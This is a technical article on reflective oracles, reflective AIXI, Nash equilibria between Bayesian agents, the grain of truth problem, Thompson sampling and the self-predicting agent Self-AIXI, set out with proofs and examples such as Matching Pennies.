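| **Planning** | Exact, over an infinite future | Approximate, over finitely many steps |

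For pure prediction, the universal inductor is closer to what Solomonoff intended, and it has the same kind of convergence guarantee. But its limit on calls excludes some worlds that a reflective oracle can handle, and the reflective oracle is better for studying agents that plan optimally or that start from different beliefs. The universal inductor may not remove all arbitrariness either, since Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether a given prior determines a single inductor. They leave combining the advantages of the two to future work.

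A construction by Kusum shows that restricting queries to one predictor need not discard information about the individual hypotheses. It numbers all pairs of a machine and an input, then changes $\xi$'s forecast after one string for each pair. After the string of $n-1$ ones followed by a zero, the new predictor gives 1 a probability of $(1+q)/3$, where $q$ is the completed probability that the machine in the $n$th pair outputs 1 on that pair's input. Anyone who can look up the new predictor's forecasts can recover $q$ for every pair, and therefore every hypothesis in the class. Any sequence begins with at most one of these strings, so the change adds at most $\log_2 3$ (about 1.6) bits to the log loss on that sequence. Whether the original $\xi$'s forecasts already contain all this information is an open question.

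## How does AIXI change when it has a reflective oracle?

With a reflective oracle, a predictor can be one of its own hypotheses. AIXI also chooses actions, so an environment can contain a second AIXI only if some machine with the oracle can make AIXI's choices exactly. In their 2015 talk, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced such an agent, reflective AIXI, and stated without proof that a machine with the oracle can find its best actions. Leike and colleagues proved this the following year.

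Reflective AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a machine with the oracle can produce. Such a machine takes the history and the latest action and outputs the next observation and reward. If the machine might run forever without producing an output, the oracle fills in the missing probability. The agent combines these hypotheses into a mixture, much as the reflective predictor does, but takes its own actions as inputs instead of predicting them. New observations and rewards therefore change the weights of the hypotheses, but the agent's choice of action doesn't. Reflective AIXI is a policy that maximizes expected discounted reward under this mixture.

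### The value of an action

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reward at step $t$ counts with weight $\gamma_t$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the weights from step $t$ onward, which has to be finite. Let $h$ be the history before step $t$, and let $e$ be the next observation together with its reward $r$. In an environment $\nu$, the value of an action $a$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards:

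$$V^*(ha)=\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha)\left[\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma_t}\,r+\frac{\Gamma_{t+1}}{\Gamma_t}\,V^*(hae)\right],\qquad V^*(h)=\max_a V^*(ha).$$

The two fractions add up to one, so an action's value is a weighted average of the current reward and the value of what comes next. This average always lies between 0 and 1. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, both fractions are 1/2.

The formula covers infinitely many future steps, but the agent can estimate the value by looking only $m$ steps ahead, averaging over the possible observations and picking the best action at each step. It gets a lower bound by assuming that all later rewards are 0 and an upper bound by assuming that they are all 1. The bounds differ by $\Gamma_{t+m}/\Gamma_t$. When each reward counts half as much as the one before, this difference is $2^{-m}$, so looking ten steps ahead gives the value to within 1/1000.

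For these estimates, the agent needs the environment's probabilities to any precision, which it gets by binary search. It also needs $\Gamma_t$, and Wyeth and colleagues point out that computing each $\gamma_t$ separately is not enough. For example, let $\gamma_t$ be the sum of $2^{-n}$ over all programs $n$ that halt after exactly $t$ steps. We can compute each $\gamma_t$ to any precision by running programs for $t$ steps. But computing their total would solve the halting problem, so the agent could not tell how much rewards beyond its lookahead might matter.

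### Breaking ties

Precise estimates still don't always determine which action to take. Suppose again that each reward counts half as much as the one before. Action $\alpha$ brings a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while action $\beta$ brings nothing now and a reward of 1 at every later step. Both are worth exactly 1/2. After looking $m$ steps ahead, the agent can tell that $\alpha$ is worth between $1/2$ and $1/2+2^{-m}$, and that $\beta$ is worth between $1/2-2^{-m}$ and $1/2$. The intervals shrink but always share the point 1/2, so an agent that waits for them to separate never acts.

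The agent could instead stop at a fixed precision and take whichever action looks better. It would then always act, but it might choose the worse action when the difference is very small. Leike and Hutter showed that accepting a small loss also makes ordinary AIXI easier to compute. For any allowed loss $\varepsilon$ above zero, they constructed a version whose actions an algorithm can eventually settle on by revising its guesses, which is impossible for exact AIXI.

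Reflective AIXI avoids the loss by querying the oracle, like the one-query agent from the discussion of games. That agent's query was about a machine that runs the world program once for each action. This doesn't work here, because no finite run gives the total reward of an endless future. Instead, the query is about a comparison machine $T$ that uses the estimates above and outputs 1 with probability

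$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid h)=\frac{V^*(h\alpha)-V^*(h\beta)+1}{2}.$$

Because $T$ can approximate the right-hand side to any precision, it can produce this probability with the sampling method used earlier for completions, and it halts with probability one. The agent queries the oracle about $T$ at threshold 1/2 and takes $\alpha$ if the answer is 1 and $\beta$ if it is 0.

As with the one-query agent, the oracle's answer always leads to a best action, however small the difference in value. If $\beta$ in the example gave no reward at the thousandth step, $\alpha$ would be better by $2^{-1000}$, and the oracle's answer would still lead to $\alpha$ every time. The earlier method for more than two actions also works here.

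The action values assume optimal behavior at every later step, so we still have to show that the policy as a whole achieves them. Let $V^\pi(h)$ be the value of following the agent's policy. The current action maximizes the action value, so any gap $V^*(h)-V^\pi(h)$ must come from later steps, and it equals $\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$ times the expected gap at the next step. No gap can exceed 1, so repeating this argument for $k$ steps shows that the gap is at most $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$. This bound goes to zero as $k$ grows, so the gap is zero and the policy is optimal.

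### Why the optimal policy is random

Every environment also has a deterministic optimal policy, since we can pick one best action after each history. But Leike and colleagues note that machines with the oracle typically can't compute such a policy.

Wyeth and colleagues describe an opponent that helps show why. Suppose the agent plays repeated Matching Pennies as Even, so it wins a round by matching the opponent's move. The opponent has a numbered list of all machines. In round $n$, it queries the oracle at threshold 1/2 about what machine $n$ would play after the current history, and plays the opposite of the answer. Suppose also that each reward counts a third as much as the one before, so winning the current round is worth twice as much as winning all later rounds.

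If machine $n$ computes a deterministic policy, an agent following it is certain to lose round $n$. The other action would have been certain to win, and nothing later can make up for the loss, so the policy is not optimal. Since this applies to every machine on the list, no machine can compute a deterministic optimal policy for this environment.

The oracle-based policy is also on the list, say as machine $m$. For the same reason as in one-shot Matching Pennies, it must play heads with probability 1/2 in round $m$, and the oracle has to make the policy's two actions equally good.

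### Environments that contain other AIXIs

Reflective AIXI's policy is reflective-oracle-computable, meaning that some machine with the oracle produces it. We can therefore write an environment in which one reflective AIXI plays Matching Pennies against another. This environment is one of the first agent's hypotheses and has a positive prior weight. The second agent can likewise have the first among its hypotheses. Leike and colleagues prove this for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, and the two agents need not have the same prior.

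The oracle removes two obstacles that ordinary AIXI faces when it chooses an action. First, a program can in general approximate the probabilities in ordinary AIXI's hypotheses only from below, so the agent lacks upper bounds on its action values. Completion fixes this by turning every hypothesis into a full probability distribution. Second, even with upper bounds, some actions could be exactly tied, and the query at threshold 1/2 resolves these ties.

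The change also affects a single agent that tries to learn about a world that includes its own behavior. Wyeth and Hutter explain that ordinary AIXI's actions come from a process outside its class of hypotheses. So when they study whether a related agent can learn to predict its own history, they assume the worst case, that an adversary chooses the actions. Reflective AIXI doesn't need this assumption because its actions come from a machine of the same kind as its hypotheses.

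### Players who know each other's programs

A positive prior weight for another AIXI doesn't determine what the two agents will do when they meet. In their talk, Fallenstein and colleagues said that a reflective AIXI will roughly play a Nash equilibrium if it learns that its world contains another AIXI. An exact result holds for players who already know the game and everyone's programs, and so have nothing to learn.

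The games here can go on forever. At each step, all players act at once, and the game gives each player its own observation and reward. A player sees only its own actions, observations and rewards. Its subjective environment is the game together with all the other players. For player $i$, the probability of the next observation and reward $e$, after history $h$ and action $a$, is

$$\sigma_i(e\mid ha)=\frac{P(hae)}{P(ha)},$$

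where both probabilities include every possible course of events that player $i$ can't see. Each is a sum of products, with factors for the game, for the other players' policies and for player $i$'s own policy. Player $i$'s factors are the same above and below the line, so they cancel, as Wyeth and colleagues show. The subjective environment therefore doesn't depend on player $i$'s own policy, and we can ask which policy is optimal in it.

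The best policy for player 1 still depends on player 2's policy, which depends on player 1's. We start with an algorithm that takes programs for the game and all the players and outputs a program for each player's subjective environment. A second algorithm takes a program for an environment and outputs the optimal policy described above. Running the first algorithm and then the second turns any list of players into a list of best replies to those players. We need a list whose members are already best replies to each other.

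Wyeth and colleagues use Kleene's recursion theorem to write a single program that obtains its own code and takes a player's number as an extra input. The program fills in each number from 1 to $n$ in that code, which gives it the programs of all $n$ players. It then constructs the best reply to the other players' programs for its own number and follows it. Because the other players actually use those programs, every player's policy is optimal against the others.

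The recursion theorem doesn't guarantee that these programs halt. Two players who run each other's code have well-defined programs, but they loop forever. The programs here do halt, because a player with two actions only has to write down its comparison machine and make one query about it. The comparison machine doesn't run the other players, because it can get their action probabilities from the oracle by binary search. So for any game that a probabilistic Turing machine can run, mutually optimal policies exist and are reflective-oracle-computable. They form a Nash equilibrium, and the players can plan over an infinite future, unlike in the earlier one-shot games.

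### Behavior after moves that nobody makes

Leike and colleagues conclude that this equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that every player's policy is optimal after every history, including histories that never occur. A two-move game shows that a Nash equilibrium doesn't require this. Player 1 either enters a market or stays out. If player 1 enters, player 2 sees this and either shares the market or fights.

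| Outcome | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays out** | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Player 1 enters, player 2 shares** | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| **Player 1 enters, player 2 fights** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 2's policy is to fight if player 1 enters. Player 1 then does best to stay out. Player 2 can't gain by changing its policy, because it never has to fight. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it rests on a threat that player 2 has no reason to carry out. Once player 1 enters, player 2 gets 1/2 by sharing and nothing by fighting. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, player 2 would therefore share, so player 1 enters.

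A player with a reflective oracle should reach the same result. If player 2's comparison machine outputs 1 in favor of sharing, then after an entry it does so with probability $(1/2-0+1)/2=3/4$. The oracle must therefore answer 1, and player 2 shares.

However, this calculation needs a subjective environment that covers the case where player 1 enters. If player 1's policy is never to enter, player 2's formula for what happens after entry becomes 0/0. A comparison machine evaluating it may never halt, and the oracle can then answer that player 2 should fight. The empty threat would still give player 1 good reason to stay out.

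Histories that only a player's own policy rules out don't cause this problem, because that player's factors cancel. In games where everyone sees every move, the comparison machine can avoid the problem by skipping the division and taking the probabilities of the next step directly from the game's rules and the other players' policies. In the example, this gives player 2 the correct rewards for sharing and fighting, even if player 1 never enters. In games with hidden moves, an observation that should have been impossible may have several explanations, and the players' policies don't determine how likely each one is. Game theorists use stronger concepts, such as sequential equilibrium, that add conditions on what players believe in these cases.

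## Do agents that share an oracle learn to play an equilibrium?

Most players don't know each other's programs and must learn how their opponents behave by watching them. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such learning can lead players to an equilibrium in a repeated game. Their theorem assumes that no player has ruled out what the others actually do. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years to find a large class of strategies that meets this condition, and that class depends on reflective oracles.

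### What Kalai and Lehrer proved

The same players repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs but doesn't have to know its opponents'. It sees everyone's moves and values later payoffs less than earlier ones. It starts with beliefs about the strategy each opponent might be using, updates them by Bayes' rule, and plays a best reply to them.

Kalai and Lehrer say that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the opponents actually use. If every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict the future of the game accurately. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is also almost surely a time after which their play closely resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own strategy.

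The players' predictions become accurate because of dominance. As in Solomonoff induction, a player's total prediction penalty exceeds that of someone who knew the opponents' strategies by at most a fixed amount, however long the game lasts. The player's forecasts must therefore become nearly as good as that person's. Each player then chooses a best reply to nearly correct forecasts, which is close to what a Nash equilibrium requires.

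However, the forecasts only become accurate about what actually happens. Suppose two players cooperate because each wrongly expects the other to punish a single defection forever. Neither ever defects, so neither discovers the mistake. Their strategies may not be best replies to each other, but they play as they would if both threats were real. With real threats, cooperation can be an equilibrium. This is why the theorem is about the players' play and not their full strategies.

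### A small class that works, until we add tit-for-tat

The condition is hard to meet because a player's strategy depends on its beliefs. If all players are Bayesian, the strategies they consider possible must include the best replies to their own beliefs about those strategies. A class with one equilibrium strategy per player meets this condition but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, and a probability distribution can give positive weight to only countably many strategies. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class between these extremes that meets the condition.

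Leike and colleagues illustrate the problem with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each round's payoff counts half as much as the one before. The payoffs are as follows.

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The class consists of grim-trigger policies. All but one cooperate until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The remaining policy has no fixed round and defects only after the opponent does.

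Suppose a player believes that its opponent uses one of these policies but doesn't know which. Once either player has defected, the opponent will keep defecting, so the player should defect forever too. Until then, both have always cooperated, so there is only one possible history of each length, and the player only has to choose when to defect first, if ever. Its best reply is therefore another grim-trigger policy, whatever it believes about which one it faces. Two such players either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

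Suppose the possible opponents also include tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. A player gives 90% probability to an opponent that always defects, 9% to tit-for-tat, and 1% to the other grim-trigger policies. The player defects in the first round. If the opponent cooperates, it isn't the one that always defects, so the probability of tit-for-tat rises to 90%. Against tit-for-tat, returning to cooperation brings 0 in the next round and 3/4 in every round after that, which averages 3/8 with this discounting, compared with 1/4 for defecting forever. The player should therefore cooperate in the second round, even allowing for the 10% chance that the opponent will never cooperate again.

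No policy in the enlarged class defects first and then returns to cooperation. We could add one that does, but beliefs that include it may have further best replies outside the class, so we might have to keep adding policies forever.

### A large class that contains its own best replies

The class of reflective-oracle-computable policies includes every computable policy, such as tit-for-tat and the grim-trigger policies. The class is countable, so a prior can give every policy in it a positive weight.

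Wyeth and colleagues show that this class also contains a policy $\zeta$ that dominates every policy in it, as a mixture dominates its hypotheses. They construct $\zeta$ like the predictor that divides by its own completed predictions, except that $\zeta$ predicts a player's actions from what that player has seen.

A player who doesn't know its opponents' policies can therefore model each of them as $\zeta$, so its subjective environment consists of the game and one copy of $\zeta$ for each opponent. A machine with the oracle can calculate this environment's probabilities to any precision, so the comparison machine from the discussion of AIXI yields a best reply that is also in the class. Every opponent that reasons this way also has a policy in the class, and $\zeta$ gives that policy a positive weight. If the player has two opponents, whose policies have weights $2^{-100}$ and $2^{-50}$,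 its beliefs give every history at least $2^{-150}$ times its true probability.

The theorem implies that Bayesian players learn to predict each other in repeated Matching Pennies. This looks paradoxical at first, because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, and two deterministic players can't both predict each other in this game. But as with AIXI, the deterministic best replies may lie outside the class, and the best replies inside it use the oracle to break ties at random. If the players care almost only about the current round, they end up playing heads about half the time.

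### What the 2025 paper added

The 2016 results on reflective AIXI already gave a Bayesian agent a grain of truth in environments that contain other Bayesian agents. Leike and colleagues said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies immediately to known repeated games.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, point out that the 2016 paper neither proved this last step nor explicitly constructed the class of policies the step needs. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to separate beliefs about each opponent's strategy, but the 2016 paper used a mixture over whole environments. The dominant policy $\zeta$ supplies those separate beliefs, and the 2025 paper uses it to give the full proof for known repeated games.

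The theorem requires the players to be Bayesian, but they don't have to know this about each other. Each player only has to assign nonzero probability to the others' policies.

The conclusion also became weaker. The 2016 paper said that each player's policy eventually becomes an $\varepsilon$-best response, meaning that switching to any other policy would gain the player less than $\varepsilon$. Under the 2025 theorem, play only comes to resemble that of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. This allows for players who are wrong about threats that nobody ever has to carry out.

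### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

Before 2015, there were good reasons to doubt that any large class could work. In papers from 1997 and 2005, the economist John Nachbar studied repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player could guarantee itself more by seeing the opponent's move first. Matching Pennies is one of them. He proved that no class of policies for such a game meets all of these conditions, which Wyeth and colleagues summarize:

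| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Learnability | Each player learns to predict the other's actions |
| Caution and symmetry | The class still contains a policy after simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails |
| Purity | For some $\varepsilon$ above zero, every random policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class that only takes actions to which the random policy gives a probability above $\varepsilon$ |
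| Consistency | Each player always has an $\varepsilon$-best response in the class |

Matching Pennies shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose Even's best reply to its beliefs is deterministic. A simple change turns it into a policy for Odd that computes Even's next move and plays the opposite, so Odd's class contains that policy. If Even faces this policy and learns to predict it, Even should start matching its moves. But the policy always plays the opposite of Even's move, so Even loses every round. If Even's best reply is random, purity provides a deterministic one to use instead, and the same conflict follows.

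The reflective class meets every condition except purity. To show that purity fails, Wyeth and colleagues use the policy that appeared earlier as an opponent for AIXI. In round $n$, this policy plays the opposite of the oracle's answer about machine $n$. Any deterministic counterpart in the class would be some machine on the list, and in that machine's round it would take an action that the policy is certain not to take.

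The drawback of this escape is that players sometimes need the oracle's randomness. As the AIXI example showed, no machine on the list can compute a deterministic best reply to this policy. If each reward counts a third as much as the one before, machine $n$ gives up at least a third of the total reward still available in round $n$, so it isn't even close to a best reply. Anyone who accepts mixed strategies may consider this a minor drawback, since the equilibrium of Matching Pennies requires randomness anyway. It is more serious if the theorem is supposed to explain where the players' probabilities come from, because a player's code only determines when to consult the oracle, while the oracle determines how often each answer comes up.

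### Foster and Young's random payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found an obstacle that doesn't depend on the players' priors or on how they learn. In their example, Even and Odd play Matching Pennies, and the loser buys the winner a snack. Even wins if the pennies match, and gets an ice cream cone for two heads or a milkshake for two tails. Odd wins if they differ, and gets a coke for playing tails or a bag of chips for playing heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

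Suppose that after ten rounds Odd expects Even to play heads with probability 0.127. If Odd cares only about the next round, it will randomize only if its two options are exactly equally good:

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone})+0.873\,u(\text{eat chips})=0.127\,u(\text{drink coke})+0.873\,u(\text{buy shake}).$$

If Odd's tastes are random real numbers, they satisfy this equation with probability zero. Odd might make a different forecast after a different history, but there are only countably many finite histories, and so countably many such equations, so the chance that Odd's tastes satisfy any of them is still zero. After every history, Odd therefore plays either heads or tails with certainty, and so does Even. As in ordinary Matching Pennies, they can't both be predicting correctly.

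James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future, and Foster and Young extended it to players with any amount of patience, as long as they discount later payoffs. They start from a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. They add a small random real number to each payoff, once, before play begins. If these numbers are small enough, then with probability one, some player never learns to predict the other and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. In the proof, if both players learned to predict each other, they would have to randomize for many rounds in a row, but they would be willing to do so only for a set of payoffs that has probability zero.

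Both Leike and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their players and games are programs. Programs can specify only countably many payoffs, so a random real number almost certainly isn't one of them. Foster and Young's argument shows that, for almost all real payoffs, countably many forecasts can't produce exact ties, but they might still produce the ties needed for a countable list of payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues note that the oracle can complete looping machines in different ways, which lets it influence a player's beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

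So the convergence theorem covers only payoffs that Foster and Young's random draw would almost never produce. This restriction is mild in one sense, since it allows any payoff that can be written as a fraction. The exact ties are harder to accept. The players converge because the oracle adjusts their beliefs until two options have exactly the same value, which ordinary learning from observed moves would not do.

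Foster and Young's result doesn't rule out weaker kinds of success. It applies to players who act on every difference in expected payoff, however tiny, so players who sometimes accept a slightly worse option may still learn. The players' average behavior can also look like an equilibrium. In fictitious play of Matching Pennies, for example, each player assumes that the other will choose heads as often as it has so far, and plays a best reply. The long-run frequencies of heads and tails then approach one half, although the players needn't learn to predict each other's next moves.

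### When the players don't know the game

So far the players have known the rules and their own payoffs. If they have to learn these too, a grain of truth is no longer enough to ensure that they learn to play an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents who play repeated Matching Pennies without knowing it, and who may not even suspect that another player exists. The first agent plays Even and repeats heads, heads, tails. The second plays Odd and always chooses heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds.

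The first agent could win every round by always playing heads, and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each can have a prior under which its current behavior is optimal. Leike and colleagues call such a prior dogmatic, because it gives a very high probability to environments where any departure from a particular policy leads to a reward of 0 forever.

To build a simple dogmatic prior, we can take an ordinary prior and split each environment's weight. The environment keeps 5%, and the other 95% goes to a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the prescribed policy but gives no reward once the agent departs from it. As long as the agent conforms, each environment and its copy make the same predictions, so experience never changes the 5:95 split. The agent therefore expects at most 0.05 if it departs. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the second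 agent's actual future rewards are never worth less than 1/7, so it keeps playing heads. The true environment has a positive weight throughout, and the agent's predictions about its own rewards become accurate, but the two agents never approach an equilibrium.

This can't happen if the agents know that they are playing Matching Pennies. A player who flips a coin wins half the time on average whatever the opponent does, so no belief about the opponent could make the second agent settle for winning a third of the time. An agent that doesn't know the rules can believe in a punishment that no opponent could inflict.

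### Thompson sampling

The agents need to explore more than Bayesian planning tells them to. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, makes them do this by having them act on hypotheses that they don't consider the most likely. The version that Leike and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues use repeats the following steps:

1. The agent updates the weights of all the environments it considers possible.
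2. It picks one environment at random, with a probability equal to its current weight.
3. It follows the optimal policy for that environment for a whole effective horizon, as if it were certain that the environment is the true one.

The effective horizon is the number of steps it takes for the remaining discount weight to fall to a small fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of its current value. If each reward counts half as much as the one before and $\varepsilon_t$ is 1/1000, the horizon is ten steps. The agent must stick with its choice for that long because some plans take many steps to produce reward. The fraction $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks toward zero over time, so later trials cover more of the future.

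With the dogmatic prior above, the agent has a 5% chance in each trial of picking an environment without the punishment. When it does, it tries something other than the prescribed policy, and the first reward it receives after that rules out all the punishing copies.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. This means that in every environment $\mu$ in the class, the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero:

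$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\right]\to 0.$$

The two values are those of the best policy and the agent's policy $\pi$, given the history $h_t$ so far. The comparison ignores opportunities that the agent has already lost. If an experiment leads the agent into a trap where every action gives a reward of 0 forever, its shortfall from then on is zero, so it counts as optimal.

The single-agent result extends to games because each agent's subjective environment is in the class. The other agents change their behavior as they learn, but their learning rules are fixed programs, so the environment is still a single hypothesis. Each agent's expected shortfall therefore goes to zero. If the expected shortfall is 0.001, the probability of a shortfall of 0.1 or more is at most 1%, because otherwise the average would be higher. So for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, the probability that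 an agent's policy is an $\varepsilon$-best response approaches one. This holds for any game that a machine with the oracle can run, including games that never repeat. The policies are limit-computable for a suitable oracle.

In Matching Pennies, each agent can secure 1/2 by flipping a coin, and the two agents' values add up to one. So once both play $\varepsilon$-best responses, neither can get much more or less than 1/2, and the pattern of two thirds and one third can't last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium.

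The proof also requires Thompson sampling to be reflective-oracle-computable, since every agent is part of the others' environments. Wyeth and colleagues found that this limits which priors the agents can use. Thompson sampling has to pick a particular environment, and the simplicity prior's weights add up to less than one, so it sometimes picks nothing, like the rejection sampler, and the agent's behavior is then undefined. The 2016 paper had called this shortfall in the weights unimportant. Wyeth and colleagues instead require weights that add up to one and that a machine with the oracle can calculate to any precision. They don't know whether the oracle could complete the simplicity prior's weights one at a time so that they add up to one.

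This convergence is weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's in one respect. Their players almost surely end up playing close to an equilibrium and stay close from then on. With Thompson sampling, the probability of a bad response at any given step goes to zero, but bad responses may never stop entirely.

It also implies little about how the agents behave after moves they hardly ever make. Suppose two agents repeatedly play the market-entry game from the previous section, and player 1 almost always stays out. Player 2 then gets little evidence about what happens after an entry, and may keep planning to fight even though sharing would give it a higher payoff. Its policy can still be an $\varepsilon$-best response, because the mistake almost never matters. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since agents can't learn about parts of an unknown environment they don't interact with.

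An agent using Thompson sampling also wastes many whole horizons before it converges, because each time it picks a wrong hypothesis, it acts on it for a full horizon. With the dogmatic prior, the second agent goes through an average of 19 fruitless trials before it first tests the punishment. An agent whose rewards halve in importance at every step cares about almost nothing beyond the next ten steps, so by its own standards it loses nearly everything it could have gained at the time in each wasted trial. If the punishment is real, the agent loses all its future rewards the first time it runs the test.

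## What happens when an agent predicts its own actions?

The players in the previous section learn to predict everyone except themselves. Reflective AIXI also treats its own action as a free input, and it plans its later moves assuming it will carry them out. But its policy comes from a machine with the oracle, so the agent could predict that policy like any other. It would then have beliefs about what it will do, based partly on what it has done so far. One reason to build an agent this way is that self-prediction can replace planning that takes a lot of computation. Another is that an agent that is part of its world may not fully control its later actions.

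### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by searching through every possible continuation, and it repeats the search after each new observation. Game-playing programs such as MuZero avoid some of this searching by training a policy to predict the results of their own searches. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea to its limit with an agent called Self-AIXI, which hardly searches.

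Self-AIXI has two mixtures. The mixture $\xi$ covers environments and learns from observations and rewards. The mixture $\zeta$ covers policies and learns from the agent's own actions. After a history $h$, the agent takes the action with the highest value $Q(ha)$, where

$$Q(ha)=\sum_e \xi(e\mid ha)\left[\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma_t}\,r+\frac{\Gamma_{t+1}}{\Gamma_t}\,V(hae)\right],\qquad V(h)=\sum_a \zeta(a\mid h)\,Q(ha).$$

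The first equation has the same form as AIXI's. The second averages over the actions Self-AIXI expects to take, where AIXI would use the value of the best action. Self-AIXI therefore optimizes only its current action and predicts its later ones.

Predicting its own future actions can change what an agent does now. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of an agent on an island that could swim to a better one. Suppose staying is worth 0.5. Once in the water, the agent can swim, which is worth 1, or sink, which is worth 0. AIXI assumes it will swim, so it values jumping in at 1 and jumps. Self-AIXI instead predicts what it will do. If it gives itself only a 40% chance of swimming, it values jumping in at 0.4 and stays.

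The agent's pessimistic forecast is wrong. If it jumped into the water, it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and not swimming is worth 0. But it never jumps, so it never observes anything that would correct the forecast.

A jump would also be evidence about which policy the agent is following. Suppose $\zeta$ gives weight 0.6 to a policy that stays put and would sink if it were ever in the water, and weight 0.4 to a policy that jumps and then swims. Only the second policy jumps, so once the agent takes the jump into account, it expects to swim and values jumping at 1. One equation in the original paper uses the weights from before the action, which would make jumping worth 0.4. Wyeth and colleagues consider this a slip because it conflicts with the rest of the paper, and their definition updates the weights first. The 40% chance of swimming in the first example therefore already takes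 the jump into account.

### Can learning replace planning?

If $\zeta$ predicted the agent's policy perfectly after every history, $V(h)$ would be the value of the action the agent actually takes, which is the one with the highest $Q(ha)$. The second equation would then become AIXI's, and the agent would act optimally under $\xi$.

Meulemans and colleagues explain how learning might lead an agent to plan further ahead. At first, each choice improves on the predicted policy by one step. As $\zeta$ learns to predict these improved choices, the values start to include the improvement, and the next choice adds another step. The agent then acts as if it were planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on.

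Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance converges in expectation to AIXI's, given two assumptions that they did not establish. They also ran simple approximations of both agents in five environments. The self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in the other two.

The first assumption is that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class that $\zeta$ covers. Otherwise, $\zeta$ is not guaranteed to learn to predict it. Adding $\zeta$ to its own class is easy, because averaging $\zeta$ with itself leaves it unchanged, but adding the agent's policy changes $\zeta$ and may therefore change the policy. This is the grain of truth problem again, with a single agent as both predictor and predicted.

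Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem by using the class of reflective-oracle-computable policies. If $\zeta$ is the dominant policy from the previous section and $\xi$ is a suitable mixture, a machine with the oracle can choose the action with the highest $Q(ha)$, as reflective AIXI does. Self-AIXI's policy is therefore in the class, and $\zeta$ gives it a positive weight. The oracle may have to break ties at random, whereas Catt and colleagues defined a deterministic agent.

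In one version of this result, only the policies use the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that version less interesting because $\xi$ can't be a mixture over all the environments whose probabilities an ordinary program can calculate, since no program can list them all. In the other version, environments and policies share a typed oracle, and $\xi$ dominates every environment that a machine with the oracle can produce.

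### The condition that nobody has proved

The second assumption concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. Let $\Delta(h)=V^*(h)-V(h)$ be the difference between the value of the best policy and the value the agent expects from its predicted behavior. Suppose that each reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Catt and colleagues call a policy "sensible off-policy" if, from some time on,

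$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e \xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big]$$

for some $\alpha$ with $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$. The left side uses whichever action leads to the largest shortfall, and the right side uses the action the agent takes. If $\gamma=0.9$, the left side may be at most about 11% larger than the right.

The choice on the island violates this inequality. After jumping into the water, the agent expects 0.4 but could get 1, so the shortfall is 0.6. After staying, the agent has nothing left to decide, so the shortfall is 0.

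Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues, who call the condition "reasonable off-policy", point out that nobody has shown this for any combination of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the corresponding condition for their own agents fails for Solomonoff mixtures, the most natural choice in this theory. Wyeth objects that the condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since in the island example it amounts to knowing, without ever having jumped, that you would swim.

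The reflective oracle doesn't help with this. It ensures that the agent's true policy has a positive weight, but a policy that stays on the island and would swim if it left predicts the same actions as one that stays and would sink. The agent therefore can't learn from its actions which policy it has, however long it stays. It is wrong about itself in the same way that players in a repeated game can be wrong about threats that nobody has to carry out.

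### When an agent should distrust itself

One could make the agent trust itself by having it plan ahead, as AIXI does. Wyeth argues that this would sacrifice something useful, using Samuel Alexander's example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's hardware and makes it misbehave. A robot that plans like AIXI may keep returning to such a room, because each time it plans to behave properly and trusts that it will.

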